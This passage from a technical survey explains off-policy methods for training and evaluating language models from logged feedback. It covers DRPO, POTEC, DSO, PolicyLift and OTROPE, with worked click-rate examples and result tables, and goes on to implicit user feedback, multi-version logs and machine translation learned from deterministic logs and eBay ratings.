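If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.1 for PPO and DPO but 0.01 for DRPO. The proofs assume a fixed upper limit on the importance weights, and the constants depend on this limit, which can be extremely large for whole responses. The relative error $e_\pi$ can also easily exceed 1 for whole responses, and DRPO's last term is then larger than PPO's. If the developer knows the logging probabilities, the last term disappears for DPO as well as for DRPO. The results are only upper bounds, so they do not establish which method does better on a given dataset.

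### Four combinations of right and wrong models

To test double robustness directly, Xu and colleagues built a task in which they knew the truth. A fine-tuned language model continued the first five words of film reviews from the IMDb collection, and a sentiment classifier determined the preferences. They trained a second policy with DPO and then estimated how often its reviews would beat the first model's. The wrong preference model was a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong logging policy was the language model before fine-tuning. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the mean squared errors were:

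| Inputs | 500 rows | 1,000 rows | 3,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong logging policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0460 |

The error is much smaller when either the preference model or the logging policy is right than when both are wrong, as the theory predicts. When only the logging policy is right, the error should fall in proportion to $1/n$, but it hardly falls between 1,000 and 3,000 rows. This suggests a bias of up to about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The likely cause is clipping, since Xu and colleagues capped the importance weights at 100 in this condition and at 40 when the logging policy was wrong.

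### Results on summaries and dialogue

The training experiments used two public datasets. For the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, the policy was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the available estimate of the logging policy was known to be inaccurate. A GPT-4o-based judge clearly preferred DRPO to PPO and DPO. DRPO also won between 57.5 and 98.5 per cent of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. The judge was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea, which may have favoured some methods over others.

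DRPO's results on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, depended on the preference model. With a Bradley–Terry model, DRPO won 57 per cent of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. With a more general preference model that allows circular preferences, it did best of all. On general instructions from outside the dataset, DRPO with the more general model was about as good as three DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

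These comparisons do not show how much the doubly robust correction contributed. DRPO also has a different objective from PPO, uses no value function and computes the KL penalty differently. Xu and colleagues did not compare DRPO with a version that lacks only the correction.

### What clipping does to the guarantee

In training, Xu and colleagues limited every importance weight to between 0.04 and 2.5. Unlike in PPO, responses outside this range always affect the update. But the clipped weight $\tilde w$ is no longer the correct one. For the single-reward estimator, the bias with correct logging probabilities becomes

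$$\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\psi_\theta(x,a)\Big(\frac{\tilde w}{w}-1\Big)\big(q(x,a)-\hat q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

With clipping, as with wrong logging probabilities, the estimate is therefore guaranteed to be unbiased only if the reward model is right. In the film example, the clipping range leaves the weights of A and B unchanged but reduces C's from 60 to 2.5. With the reward model that predicts 0.5 for C, the correction then moves the expected gradient only from −0.012 to −0.008, which still has the wrong sign. With a constant prediction of 0.76 and the same clipping, the expected gradient is 0.052.

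The effect on text depends on how far the policy has moved. The TL;DR experiments limited responses to 128 tokens. At that length, a cap of 2.5 retains about 80 per cent of the target policy's probability if the preference at each token is 55 to 45, and about 30 per cent if it is 61 to 39. In the second case, the lower limit also raises the weights of roughly half the logged responses. Xu and colleagues chose the range to keep the weights near 1 and the variance low, but they acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially.

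## Can similarity between texts improve the trade-off?

A long response gets an extreme importance weight because the logging policy rarely produced that exact text, though it may have produced many with nearly the same meaning. If similar texts get similar rewards, an analyst can compute one weight for a whole group by dividing the target policy's probability of producing any text in the group by the logging policy's. This weight is the average of the members' own weights, weighted by their probabilities under the logging policy, so it is less extreme than the largest of them. Grouping introduces bias wherever rewards differ within a group.

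### Grouping the three prompts

In the film example, the analyst can treat two of the three prompts as one group. The gradient estimate then uses the group's weight and score function, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{group}\mid x)$.

| Grouping | Largest weight | Expected gradient for C | Variance per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.084 | 5.28 |
| A with B | 60 | 0.094 | 5.20 |
| B with C | 8 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

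Joining A and B adds little bias because their click rates are close (0.5 and 0.6), but it barely reduces the variance because C's weight of 60 is unchanged. Joining B and C cuts the variance by a factor of more than 50 but also removes four fifths of the gradient.

Two errors cause this loss. First, nine tenths of the group's rows in the log have prompt B, so the group's estimated click rate is 0.63. The true rate under the target policy is 0.825, because that policy chooses C three quarters of the time within the group. This difference lowers C's gradient by 0.023. The other 0.045 is lost because the estimator does not distinguish B from C, so its gradient leaves out the gain from moving probability from B to C. The estimated gradient for B's logit also has the wrong sign, 0.005 instead of −0.032.

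Grouping B with C gives a lower mean squared error than plain importance sampling when the log has fewer than about 1,100 rows. If both estimators subtract a baseline of 0.76, this limit falls to about 135 rows. Grouping helps more when there are 1,000 prompts and nearly all of them are rare.

### Action embeddings

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, turned this idea into an estimator of a policy's value. Each action comes with an embedding $e$, a description such as a film's genre or a list of numbers, and the weight compares how often the two policies produce that description:

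$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi_\theta)}{p(e\mid x,\pi_0)},\qquad p(e\mid x,\pi)=\sum_a p(e\mid x,a)\,\pi(a\mid x).$$

The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy produces every description that the target policy produces, and if the action affects the reward only through its description. The first condition is easier to meet than full support because different actions can produce the same description. In one small example, the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy takes 20 per cent of the time, and another action has a weight of 4. But each action can produce any of three descriptions, with different probabilities, so the logging policy still produces all three, and their weights are only 1.5, 0.55 and 1.2.

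When the second condition fails, the bias is

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,e\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{a<b}\pi_0(a\mid x,e)\,\pi_0(b\mid x,e)\,\big(q(x,a,e)-q(x,b,e)\big)\big(w(x,b)-w(x,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $q(x,a,e)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ when it has description $e$. For the group of B and C, this gives $0.1\times0.9\times0.1\times(0.6-0.9)\times(60-2.22)=-0.156$, so the estimated click rate of the target policy is 0.604 instead of 0.76. The last factor is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. A grouping that is harmless early in training can therefore become harmful later.

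A more detailed description reduces the bias because it identifies the action more closely, but it also moves the weights closer to those of single actions. Saito and Joachims therefore suggest discarding some of the description when the reduction in variance is worth the added bias. Someone also has to supply the description. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes it from the intermediate outputs of a reward model fitted to the log, and reports better estimates than with predefined embeddings on synthetic and real data.

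### POTEC: weights between groups, regression within them

Group weights alone cannot choose between B and C. POTEC, the method of Saito and colleagues, leaves that choice to a reward model. A first-stage policy picks a cluster of actions, and a second-stage policy picks the action in that cluster with the highest predicted reward. Only the first stage needs importance weights:

$$\hat g_{\text{POTEC}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[w(x_i,c_i)\,\psi_\theta(x_i,c_i)\big(r_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_c\pi_\theta(c\mid x_i)\,\psi_\theta(x_i,c)\,\hat f\big(x_i,a^*(x_i,c)\big)\Big].$$

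Here $c_i$ is the cluster of the logged action, $\hat f$ is the reward model, and $a^*(x,c)$ is the action the second stage chooses in cluster $c$. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator with weights for clusters instead of actions.

The gradient is unbiased if the logging policy uses every cluster and the reward model correctly predicts the differences in reward between actions in the same cluster. Saito and colleagues call the second condition local correctness. Suppose B and C form a cluster and the model predicts 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. Both predictions are 0.5 too low, but the difference of 0.3 is right, so the second stage picks C. The logged rewards in the cluster average 0.63 and the model's predictions for the same rows average 0.13, so the correction adds 0.5 to the prediction for C, which gives 0.9, C's true click rate.

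POTEC thus leaves the hard part of the problem, comparing B with C, to the regression. Only ten of the log's thousand rows contain C, so the regression has to estimate the difference from those rows or from similar prompts. If the model wrongly ranks B above C, the final policy uses B and has a click rate of 0.6. POTEC becomes pure regression with a single cluster and ordinary importance weighting with one action per cluster, so the number of clusters determines where it falls between the two.

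In simulations with 2,000 actions, 30 true clusters and 4,000 logged rows, POTEC did better than regression, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, even though the researchers tuned only those three on the true test results. It still did better when they assigned 30 per cent of the actions to the wrong clusters, and was about level with the weighted methods when roughly half were wrong. POTEC also did best on two public text-classification datasets with thousands of labels, where the labels were the actions, with anything from 2 to 100 clusters. The researchers used an ordinary reward model here because the log had too few pairs of actions for the same context to train a model of differences.

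### The gradient in sentence space

POTEC clusters prompts without looking at the descriptions they produced. Kiyohara and colleagues start from those descriptions. In their setting a visitor sees only the sentence $s$, so the prompt can affect the click only through the sentence. The condition that the action has no other route to the reward therefore holds by design, and the policy gradient can be written over sentences without any error:

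$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb E_{x,\,s\sim\pi_\theta(s\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x)\,q(x,s)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta(s\mid x)=\sum_a p_{\text{LLM}}(s\mid x,a)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

The frozen language model generates sentence $s$ with probability $p_{\text{LLM}}(s\mid x,a)$ when it receives prompt $a$. A sentence's score is the average score of the prompts that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each prompt is to be the source.

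Exact sentences seldom recur, so this step alone saves little. The method, called Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), therefore replaces each sentence by its neighbourhood $\phi(s)$. A kernel $K(s,s')$ measures how similar two sentences are from the distance between their embeddings. A Gaussian kernel falls off smoothly with distance, while a uniform kernel counts every sentence within a fixed radius equally and ignores the rest. The bandwidth $\tau$ sets the width. A policy's probability of a neighbourhood is the average similarity between $s$ and the sentences that the policy produces:

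$$\pi(\phi(s)\mid x)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\pi(s'\mid x)}\big[K(s,s')\big].$$

DSO multiplies each reward by the neighbourhood's weight and score. In that product the target policy's neighbourhood probability cancels, which leaves

$$\hat g_{\text{DSO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_i}{\pi_0(\phi(s_i)\mid x_i)}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta,\;s'\sim p_{\text{LLM}}(s'\mid x_i,a)}\big[K(s_i,s')\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a)\big].$$

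For each logged visit, a program can evaluate this as follows:

1. Draw prompts from the current policy and have the frozen model write a description with each.
2. Measure how similar each new description is to the one the visitor saw.
3. Credit each prompt with the visitor's click in proportion to that similarity.
4. Divide by the logging policy's probability of the neighbourhood.

One click can thus provide information about many prompts that the service did not use on that visit, but training requires continually generating text.

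### Estimating the logging density

The denominator does not depend on the policy being trained, so the analyst needs to estimate it only once. The analyst can draw sentences from the logging policy for the same visitor and film and average their similarity to the logged sentence, as Kiyohara and colleagues did with 100 draws. Alternatively, the analyst can train a small neural network to predict that average, with squared error as the loss.

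In their synthetic tests, the network made DSO much less sensitive to the bandwidth. Their explanation is that squared error barely distinguishes a density of $10^{-5}$ from one of $10^{-4}$, so the network avoids very small values. But a density of $10^{-4}$ gives a weight ten times smaller than a density of $10^{-5}$ does. The network therefore in effect clips the weights, which adds the same kind of bias but leaves no threshold to inspect.

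DSO requires only that the logging policy can produce similar sentences. With a Gaussian kernel, this condition always holds because every sentence has some similarity to every other. Meeting it therefore does not protect against bias when the closest logged sentence is very different.

### Three sources of bias

Kiyohara and colleagues split the bias of DSO into three terms. The first and largest arises when rewards vary within a neighbourhood and the two policies favour different parts of it. This error made the group of B and C appear to have a click rate of 0.63. The third comes from giving every sentence in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's score, which hid the difference between B and C.

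The second term does not appear when the groups are separate. With a kernel, the neighbourhoods overlap, so a logged sentence belongs to many of them, with a slightly different weight and score in each. This term can be non-zero even if every sentence has the same reward. Subtracting a baseline can therefore introduce some bias, which it does not do with fixed groups.

All three terms shrink as the bandwidth shrinks, but the variance grows. A neighbourhood's weight is an average of prompt weights, so a wider neighbourhood evens out more of the differences between them. Averaging the scores lowers the variance further. If the bandwidth is extremely large, every sentence is equally similar to every other, all weights equal 1 and the scores average to zero. The estimated gradient then vanishes whatever the logged data, and the policy learns nothing.

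A doubly robust version of DSO could in principle use a reward model to remove part of the remaining variance. It would need an added term, the model's average contribution to the neighbourhood gradient. That term contains the neighbourhood score without its importance weight, so the cancellation that made DSO computable no longer occurs. Kiyohara and colleagues show that the score can be estimated with another round of importance sampling, but this brings back the noise that the reward model was meant to remove. They leave a better combination to future work.

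### Tests with simulated sentences and readers

Kiyohara and colleagues built a benchmark, OfflinePrompts, with one synthetic task and one that uses a real language model. In the synthetic task, each visitor, request, prompt and sentence is a list of five numbers. A sine function turns a request and a prompt into a sentence, so different prompts can give similar sentences. The reward depends linearly on the sentence. The researchers compared DSO with regression, importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator and POTEC over 20 random seeds.

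With 10 to 100 prompts, the methods performed more similarly. With 500 or more, performance dropped sharply for every method except DSO. With 1,000 prompts, DSO trained on 500 logged rows did better than any of the others trained on 8,000. The experiment's design favours DSO, since a linear reward guarantees that similar sentences have similar rewards. However, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings before measuring distances, so DSO's measure of similarity was imperfect.

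The second task is the film service described at the start. Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, wrote the descriptions, and the 1,000 keywords came from a website of related words. The experiment used five logs of 50,000 rows each, with five training runs per log. On average, DSO improved on descriptions written without a keyword by about five times as much as the other methods did. It used ready-made embeddings from Mistral-7B, compressed to 20 dimensions, and a bandwidth that the researchers did not tune for the task.

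The factor of five is a ratio of improvements over descriptions without a keyword. If the other methods barely improve on those descriptions, even a modest gain is a large multiple of theirs.

The rewards also call for caution because they came from a simulator, a small language model (DistilBERT) that the researchers trained to predict ratings in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. People had rated the films themselves, and Mistral-7B later wrote one general description of each film, so no rating was a reaction to a description. The simulator learned which kinds of film a user likes, and it scores a new description by how well its wording matches that taste. It has no separate check that the wording is true of the film, so calling a space adventure a tragedy might earn a high reward for a user who likes tragedies. The recorded rewards were also almost free of noise, with a standard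 deviation of 0.05, whereas a real click is 0 or 1.

Training was also unstable. Few of the 1,000 keywords had much effect, and even a policy that could query the simulator freely sometimes ended with an improvement near zero. For the logging policy, Kiyohara and colleagues picked one of these freely trained policies that had worked well and made its choices more random, so that the log would contain useful rewards. All the methods learned from the same logs, so this choice did not obviously favour DSO. But the test provides little evidence about learning from the logs of a mediocre system, the kind an operator most wants to improve.

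### A second test and a way round the weights

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller advantage in a separate experiment on the same benchmark. The experiment used 500 films, 100 keywords and 10,000 logged rows, with five training runs per method.

| Method | Average reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.103 | – |
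| Regression on prompts | 0.227 | 0.011 |
| PolicyLift | 0.236 | 0.003 |
| DSO-style policy | 0.268 | 0.046 |

The DSO-style policy had the highest average, but its gain over the logging policy was only about a third larger than regression's, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. The weights are less extreme with 100 keywords than with 1,000, and DSO helps least in that situation. Still, the fivefold gain evidently depends on the number of prompts, the log or details of the implementation.

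Schweisthal and colleagues propose PolicyLift, which needs no importance weights. It first trains a neural network to sort the logged texts into a few groups, eight in these experiments. The training favours groups that help predict the outcome and penalises groups that appear only for certain kinds of visitor. A regression then predicts the reward of each group in each context. To serve a visitor, the program picks the group with the highest predicted reward and runs the old system until it writes a text from that group.

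This last step removes the error caused by changing the mix of texts within a group. The new policy uses the groups in different proportions from the log but keeps the logged mix of texts within each group, so each group's average logged reward still applies. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's value then equals the value computed for the groups, provided there is no confounding and the old system can still write texts from the chosen group.

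The guarantee limits what the method can gain. If the film service groups B with C, PolicyLift chooses that group and raises the click rate from 0.513 to 0.63, exactly as estimated from the log, but nine tenths of the visitors still see B. If C forms its own group, the click rate could reach 0.9, but the old system would need 100 attempts on average to produce each description. Schweisthal and colleagues exclude groups with a logging probability below 3 per cent and stop after 20 attempts on this benchmark, so they would not use C as its own group. The method also requires the old system to keep running, but it needs no record of the prompts or their probabilities.

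### Which texts count as similar?

PolicyLift's tests also compare three ways of forming the groups. On OfflinePrompts, training with groups learned by predicting the reward improved on the logging policy by 0.133. The improvement was 0.090 with k-means clustering, which groups texts with nearby embeddings without using the rewards, and 0.012 with random groups. Grouping texts by general similarity therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that reward-based grouping gave.

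The gap was far wider on synthetic data, 0.158 against 0.0015, because Schweisthal and colleagues had filled the embeddings with variation that did not affect the reward. In a third test, on news headlines, random groups gained 0.040 and the proposed groups 0.048, with standard errors of nearly 0.01. Random groups contain no information about the reward, so the gain on headlines is hard to attribute to better grouping.

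### OTROPE: matching responses in embedding space

For whole responses, most importance weights are close to zero, so the doubly robust correction nearly vanishes. Xiang and colleagues quantify the error that remains. Suppose that the average weight in the log is at most $a$, that the reward model's estimate of the policy's value is off by at least $b$, and that it underrates every response by an amount between $c$ and $C$. Then the doubly robust estimate is still off by at least

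$$b-C\,a.$$

In the earlier case of 500-token responses with a preference of 61 to 39 at each token, the weights in a log of 1,000 responses typically averaged about 0.05. If a reward model rates every response 0.2 too low, the correction then raises the estimate by only 0.01, leaving an error of 0.19. The same proposition shows that the variance is also large, because the few atypical logs must contain enormous weights.

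OTROPE replaces these weights. It needs human ratings of the old model's responses, unrated responses from the new model, and a judge $\hat q$ that scores both. It then chooses a non-negative weight $v_i$ for each rated response, with all weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted collection of old responses lies as close as possible to the new responses in embedding space. The measure of closeness is the optimal-transport distance, the least total distance over which one would have to move the weight of one collection to turn it into the other. With $n$ rated responses $y_i$ and $N$ unrated ones $\tilde y_j$, the estimate of the new model's value is

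$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat q(x_j,\tilde y_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Without further restrictions, each new response gives its share of $1/N$ to the nearest rated response, so $v_i$ is the fraction of new responses whose nearest neighbour is response $i$. OTROPE then adjusts the judge's score for each new response by the judge's error on the most similar rated response. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a regularisation term that makes the matching less sharp and faster to compute. The weights always add up to 1, so they cannot all shrink towards zero and remove the correction. The method also doesn't need the models' token probabilities.

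The central assumption is that the judge's error changes smoothly with the embedding. The rating itself may change abruptly as long as the judge's scores change with it. Under this and some further conditions, the estimate converges to the truth, but one part of the error shrinks only as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings and $d_0$ is the effective dimension of the embeddings. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many ratings, which is why the researchers compress the embeddings first. The estimate is also good whatever the weights are if the judge is accurate everywhere, so the method has a form of double robustness.

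Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preferences from two public collections, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The task was to estimate how often a model's answers beat its opponents' answers, with a weighted panel of small language models as the judge. The table gives the average error over ten repetitions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target policy | Equal weights | Doubly robust | OTROPE | One large judge, no correction |
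|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the smallest average error in every row, and also when the panel voted by majority. The doubly robust estimator did no better overall than a correction that weighted all rated responses equally, but its weights came from a classifier instead of the true probabilities. OTROPE's errors varied far more between repetitions. In the second row, their standard deviation was 0.077, compared with 0.003 for the doubly robust estimator, so a single run of OTROPE could easily have done worse.

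Both parts of the method mattered. In the setting of the first row, using the panel's scores alone gave an error of 0.256, and reweighting the human ratings without a judge gave 0.258. The choice of embedding mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced the neural embeddings with counts of words and word pairs, OTROPE was best or tied for best in three of four Chatbot Arena comparisons.

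All these tests concern estimates of a policy's value. Each new response's corrected score could also serve as its reward in training, but Xiang and colleagues did not test this. Training would also move the policy away from the rated responses, so its new responses would become less and less similar to their nearest rated neighbours.

### Two texts that differ by one word

Every method here assumes some form of smoothness, and a single word can violate that assumption. Suppose the film service writes either "suitable for young children" or "not suitable for young children", and its visitors are parents. The first text has a click rate of 0.8 and the second 0.1. The logging policy wrote the first text 90 per cent of the time, and the target policy writes it 10 per cent. The target policy's true click rate is 0.17, and the true gradient for the first text's logit is 0.063.

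If the two texts fall into one group, the group has a weight of 1 because both policies always produce a text from it. The estimated click rate then equals the log's click rate, 0.73, so the bias is 0.56. The gradient is zero, so the policy would not learn to drop the word "not" even with more data.

A Gaussian kernel helps little if the embeddings are close together. At a distance of one fifth of the bandwidth, the two texts have a kernel similarity of 98 per cent, and DSO's expected gradient is 0.0013, about 2 per cent of the true value. If the click rates were swapped, the true gradient would be −0.063, but DSO's would still be slightly positive. The difference in rewards has almost disappeared, and the gradient that remains mainly reflects the larger number of logged rows with the first text.

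Making the bandwidth ten times smaller would reduce the texts' similarity to 14 per cent and so separate them, but it would also shrink every other neighbourhood and bring back much of the variance.

Methods that include a reward model can do better, because the model may capture the effect of the word "not". POTEC chooses the right text within the group if its regression correctly estimates the difference in reward. OTROPE works if its judge's scores reflect the "not". If the judge scores both texts at 0.8 and people have rated only the first, OTROPE finds no error on the nearest rated text, so the judge's error of 0.7 on the second goes uncorrected. PolicyLift would continue to serve both texts in the old proportions. Its click rate would be 0.73, as predicted, which is no worse than before, but it would not serve the better text more often.

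Learning the embedding from rewards, as *PolicyLift* and *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* do, can move such a pair apart. But the training data come from the same log, so if the old system rarely wrote "not suitable", there are few clicks from which to learn that "not" matters.

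## What happens with feedback from real users?

The estimators described so far assume that every row of a log contains the reward of interest and the probability with which a known policy chose the text. Logs from deployed language models usually violate several parts of this assumption at once.

| What the log lacks | Effect on regression | Effect on importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal readiness to respond to every text | Bias | Bias |
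| A signal that measures quality | Wrong objective | Wrong objective |
| The version of the model | None, if rewards are stable over time | Wrong weights |
| The sampling probabilities | None | Analyst must reconstruct the weights |
| Variation in the responses to a request | Predictions must extrapolate | Missing support |

### Who responds, and what a response means

Most users give no explicit reaction to the text they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand gets a heart in Meta's AI chatbot. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a signal depends on both whether the user likes the text and whether they are inclined to react in that way. For example, people often copy a good factual answer into a document but seldom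 copy a good piece of conversation.

Suppose the film service counts hearts instead of clicks. Visitors like prompts A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, as before. A pleased visitor presses the heart 10 per cent of the time after A or B, but only 4 per cent of the time after C, because C's descriptions send people straight to the film. The heart rates are then 0.05, 0.06 and 0.036, and the gradient for C is $0.6\times(0.036-0.0436)=-0.0046$. Regression with a perfect model of hearts and importance sampling with perfect weights both give this gradient. Combining them does not help, because both estimate the gradient for hearts rather than for how often visitors are pleased.

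If pleased visitors pressed the heart equally often after every prompt, the gradient would shrink but keep its direction, and the relative variance of its estimate would increase. With a response rate of 10 per cent, importance sampling needs ten times as many rows for the same relative error as it would if they all responded. With a baseline, the increase is about 70-fold, because a baseline removes little variance when nearly all rewards are zero.

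Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict whether a user likes a response and another to predict whether the user is inclined to give feedback. For each silent user, it estimates the probability that they liked the response but weren't inclined to give feedback. Wang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets of explicit ratings, from which they simulated the missing feedback. On one of them, HelpSteer, its predictions explained 31 per cent of the variation in true preferences, compared with 12 per cent for a model that treated silence as dislike, 6 per cent for one that weighted by the probability of feedback, and 10 per cent for a doubly robust one. They attribute the weak results of the last two to the fact that those models also treated silence as dislike.

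The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities for silent users are correct. The log alone cannot guarantee this, because the likelihood of the data depends only on the product of the two predictions. If 90 per cent of users like an answer and 10 per cent of those copy it, the data look the same as if 10 per cent like it and 90 per cent of those copy it. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as ratings from a random sample of users.

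Follow-up messages offer more feedback than buttons do, but someone has to interpret them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The model found no feedback in 82 per cent, negative feedback in 17 per cent and positive feedback in 1 per cent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-ups. The results probably differ partly because Liu, Zhang and Choi count a rephrased request as negative feedback. On their hand-labelled conversations, the small model GPT-4o-mini correctly identified whether feedback was present in only 42 per cent of cases.

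Users can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request. Peng and colleagues found that users also complained about justified refusals. They corrected 572 labels from such complaints in a training set of about 186,000. Without the correction, the reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent on requests that a model should refuse, and rose from 72 to 97 per cent on harmless requests that it should answer. A few hundred labels could have this effect because their errors were all in the same direction and concerned one kind of response. Importance weights would not have removed the error, because they would have multiplied the same labels.

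### Several models in one log

A service that updates its model every few weeks ends up with a log from several policies. Suppose half the film service's rows come from the old policy, which chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and half from a newer one with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the log does not record which policy made each choice and the analyst assumes the newer policy made them all, the expected gradient for C is −0.025 instead of 0.084. If the analyst assumes the old policy made them all, it is 3.2.

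With the versions on record, there are two correct ways to weight. The analyst can divide by the probability under the version that made the choice, or by the average over versions,

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\pi_k(a_i\mid x_i)},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of rows from version $k$. In the example, averaging lowers the variance per row for C's logit from 2.75 to about 0.4. A row with C no longer gets a weight of 60 just because the old policy produced it, since the newer policy produced many more like it.

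Averaging requires the old models, because the analyst has to compute every version's probability for every row. It also assumes that visitors and their tastes stayed the same. If the newer policy ran only during the holidays, when people click more, averaging inflates the estimated effect of C, because most rows with C come from that period. A regression that ignores the date has the same bias. Weighting each row by its own version's probability avoids this bias and gives the correct gradient for the two periods combined, but with higher variance.

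### Learning from a system that never varies its output

Deterministic logs were a problem in machine translation before they were one in chatbots. A commercial translation service normally shows only its highest-scoring translation. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that such services avoid learning online because it adds delay and because operators want to test each update before they release it.

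Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested whether a system could learn from such a log anyway. They simulated the feedback by scoring each logged translation from 0 to 1 against a human reference. With all logging probabilities set to 1, the importance-weighted estimate becomes

$$\hat V_{\text{det}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\,r_i.$$

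A policy can maximise this objective by giving every logged translation, good or bad, probability 1. Self-normalisation weights each logged translation relative to the others, but the policy can then reach the maximum by reproducing only the highest-scoring ones and avoiding the logged translations of all other sentences. A reward model provides the missing guidance because it also scores translations that are not in the log. The last variant multiplies the reward model's predictions by a constant chosen to minimise variance.

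They started from systems trained mainly on parliamentary proceedings and other general text, and adapted one to TED talks and another to news. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | TED talks, German to English | News, French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Self-normalised | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| With reward model | 24.2 | 26.3 |
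| With scaled reward model | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| Tuned on human translations | 25.6 | 28.1 |

When they repeated the experiment with logs of randomly sampled translations, the results were similar, so they concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable. They suggest that varied inputs make up for the lack of random sampling. The system translates the same phrase differently in different sentences, so the log contains several options for each phrase.

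This explanation fits their model well, but it may not extend to a large neural network. Their system combined 12 or 14 fixed features of a translation and adjusted only one weight for each, so every sentence in the log provided information about the same few weights. A network with billions of parameters can learn a separate rule for each kind of sentence, and then feedback on one kind helps little with another. The rewards also contained no human noise.

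The doubly robust guarantee does not apply here because the log has no support for alternative translations. The reward model's benefit comes from regression, and it appeared even though the model's predictions for TED sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average. Estimating a system's quality was harder than improving it. On 10,000 randomly sampled translations, estimates of a tuned system's BLEU score were off by 1 to 8 points, while the largest gain from training was about 2 points.

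### Star ratings and search clicks

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, moved from simulated feedback to feedback from real users of the shopping site eBay. They trained a neural system to translate product titles from English to Spanish, using a log from the site's existing translation system. Shoppers had given 148,000 star ratings to 69,412 translated titles.

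The ratings contained little information about translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings correlated at −0.05 with the shoppers'. The annotators hardly agreed among themselves either. Shoppers might have been rating the picture, the product or the purchase. Half of all titles had the full five stars.

The second signal came from searches. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the site stored both. Kreutzer and colleagues then rewarded the new system for each word in its translation that matched the query. The last column below shows how well the translated titles covered the words in shoppers' queries.

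| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 | – |
| Randomised ratings as rewards | 28.19 | – |
| Star ratings with a reward model | 28.41 | – |
| Imitating all rated titles | 34.47 | 62.9% |
| Imitating only five-star titles | 34.35 | – |
| Imitating all clicked titles | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Rewarding words that match the query | 34.52 | 68.1% |

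Training on real ratings did no better than training on random ones. Training against the reward model fitted to the real ratings raised the predicted rating, but the model greatly overrated translations with serious faults, which illustrates how regression fails on noisy labels. Nearly all the gain in BLEU came from imitating the existing system's translations, regardless of how shoppers rated them. That system was already adapted to the language of product titles, while the starting system had not been trained on any.

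The search signal raised query recall about five points above imitation, but BLEU by only 0.13. It also avoided the central difficulty of logged feedback, because the system could generate new translations and score them immediately. Clicks determined only which titles entered the dataset. The reward came from comparing words with the query, which a program can do for any translation. The experiment shows the value of a reward that a program can recompute, but not that clicks themselves can train a translation system.

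### Reward models fitted to reactions

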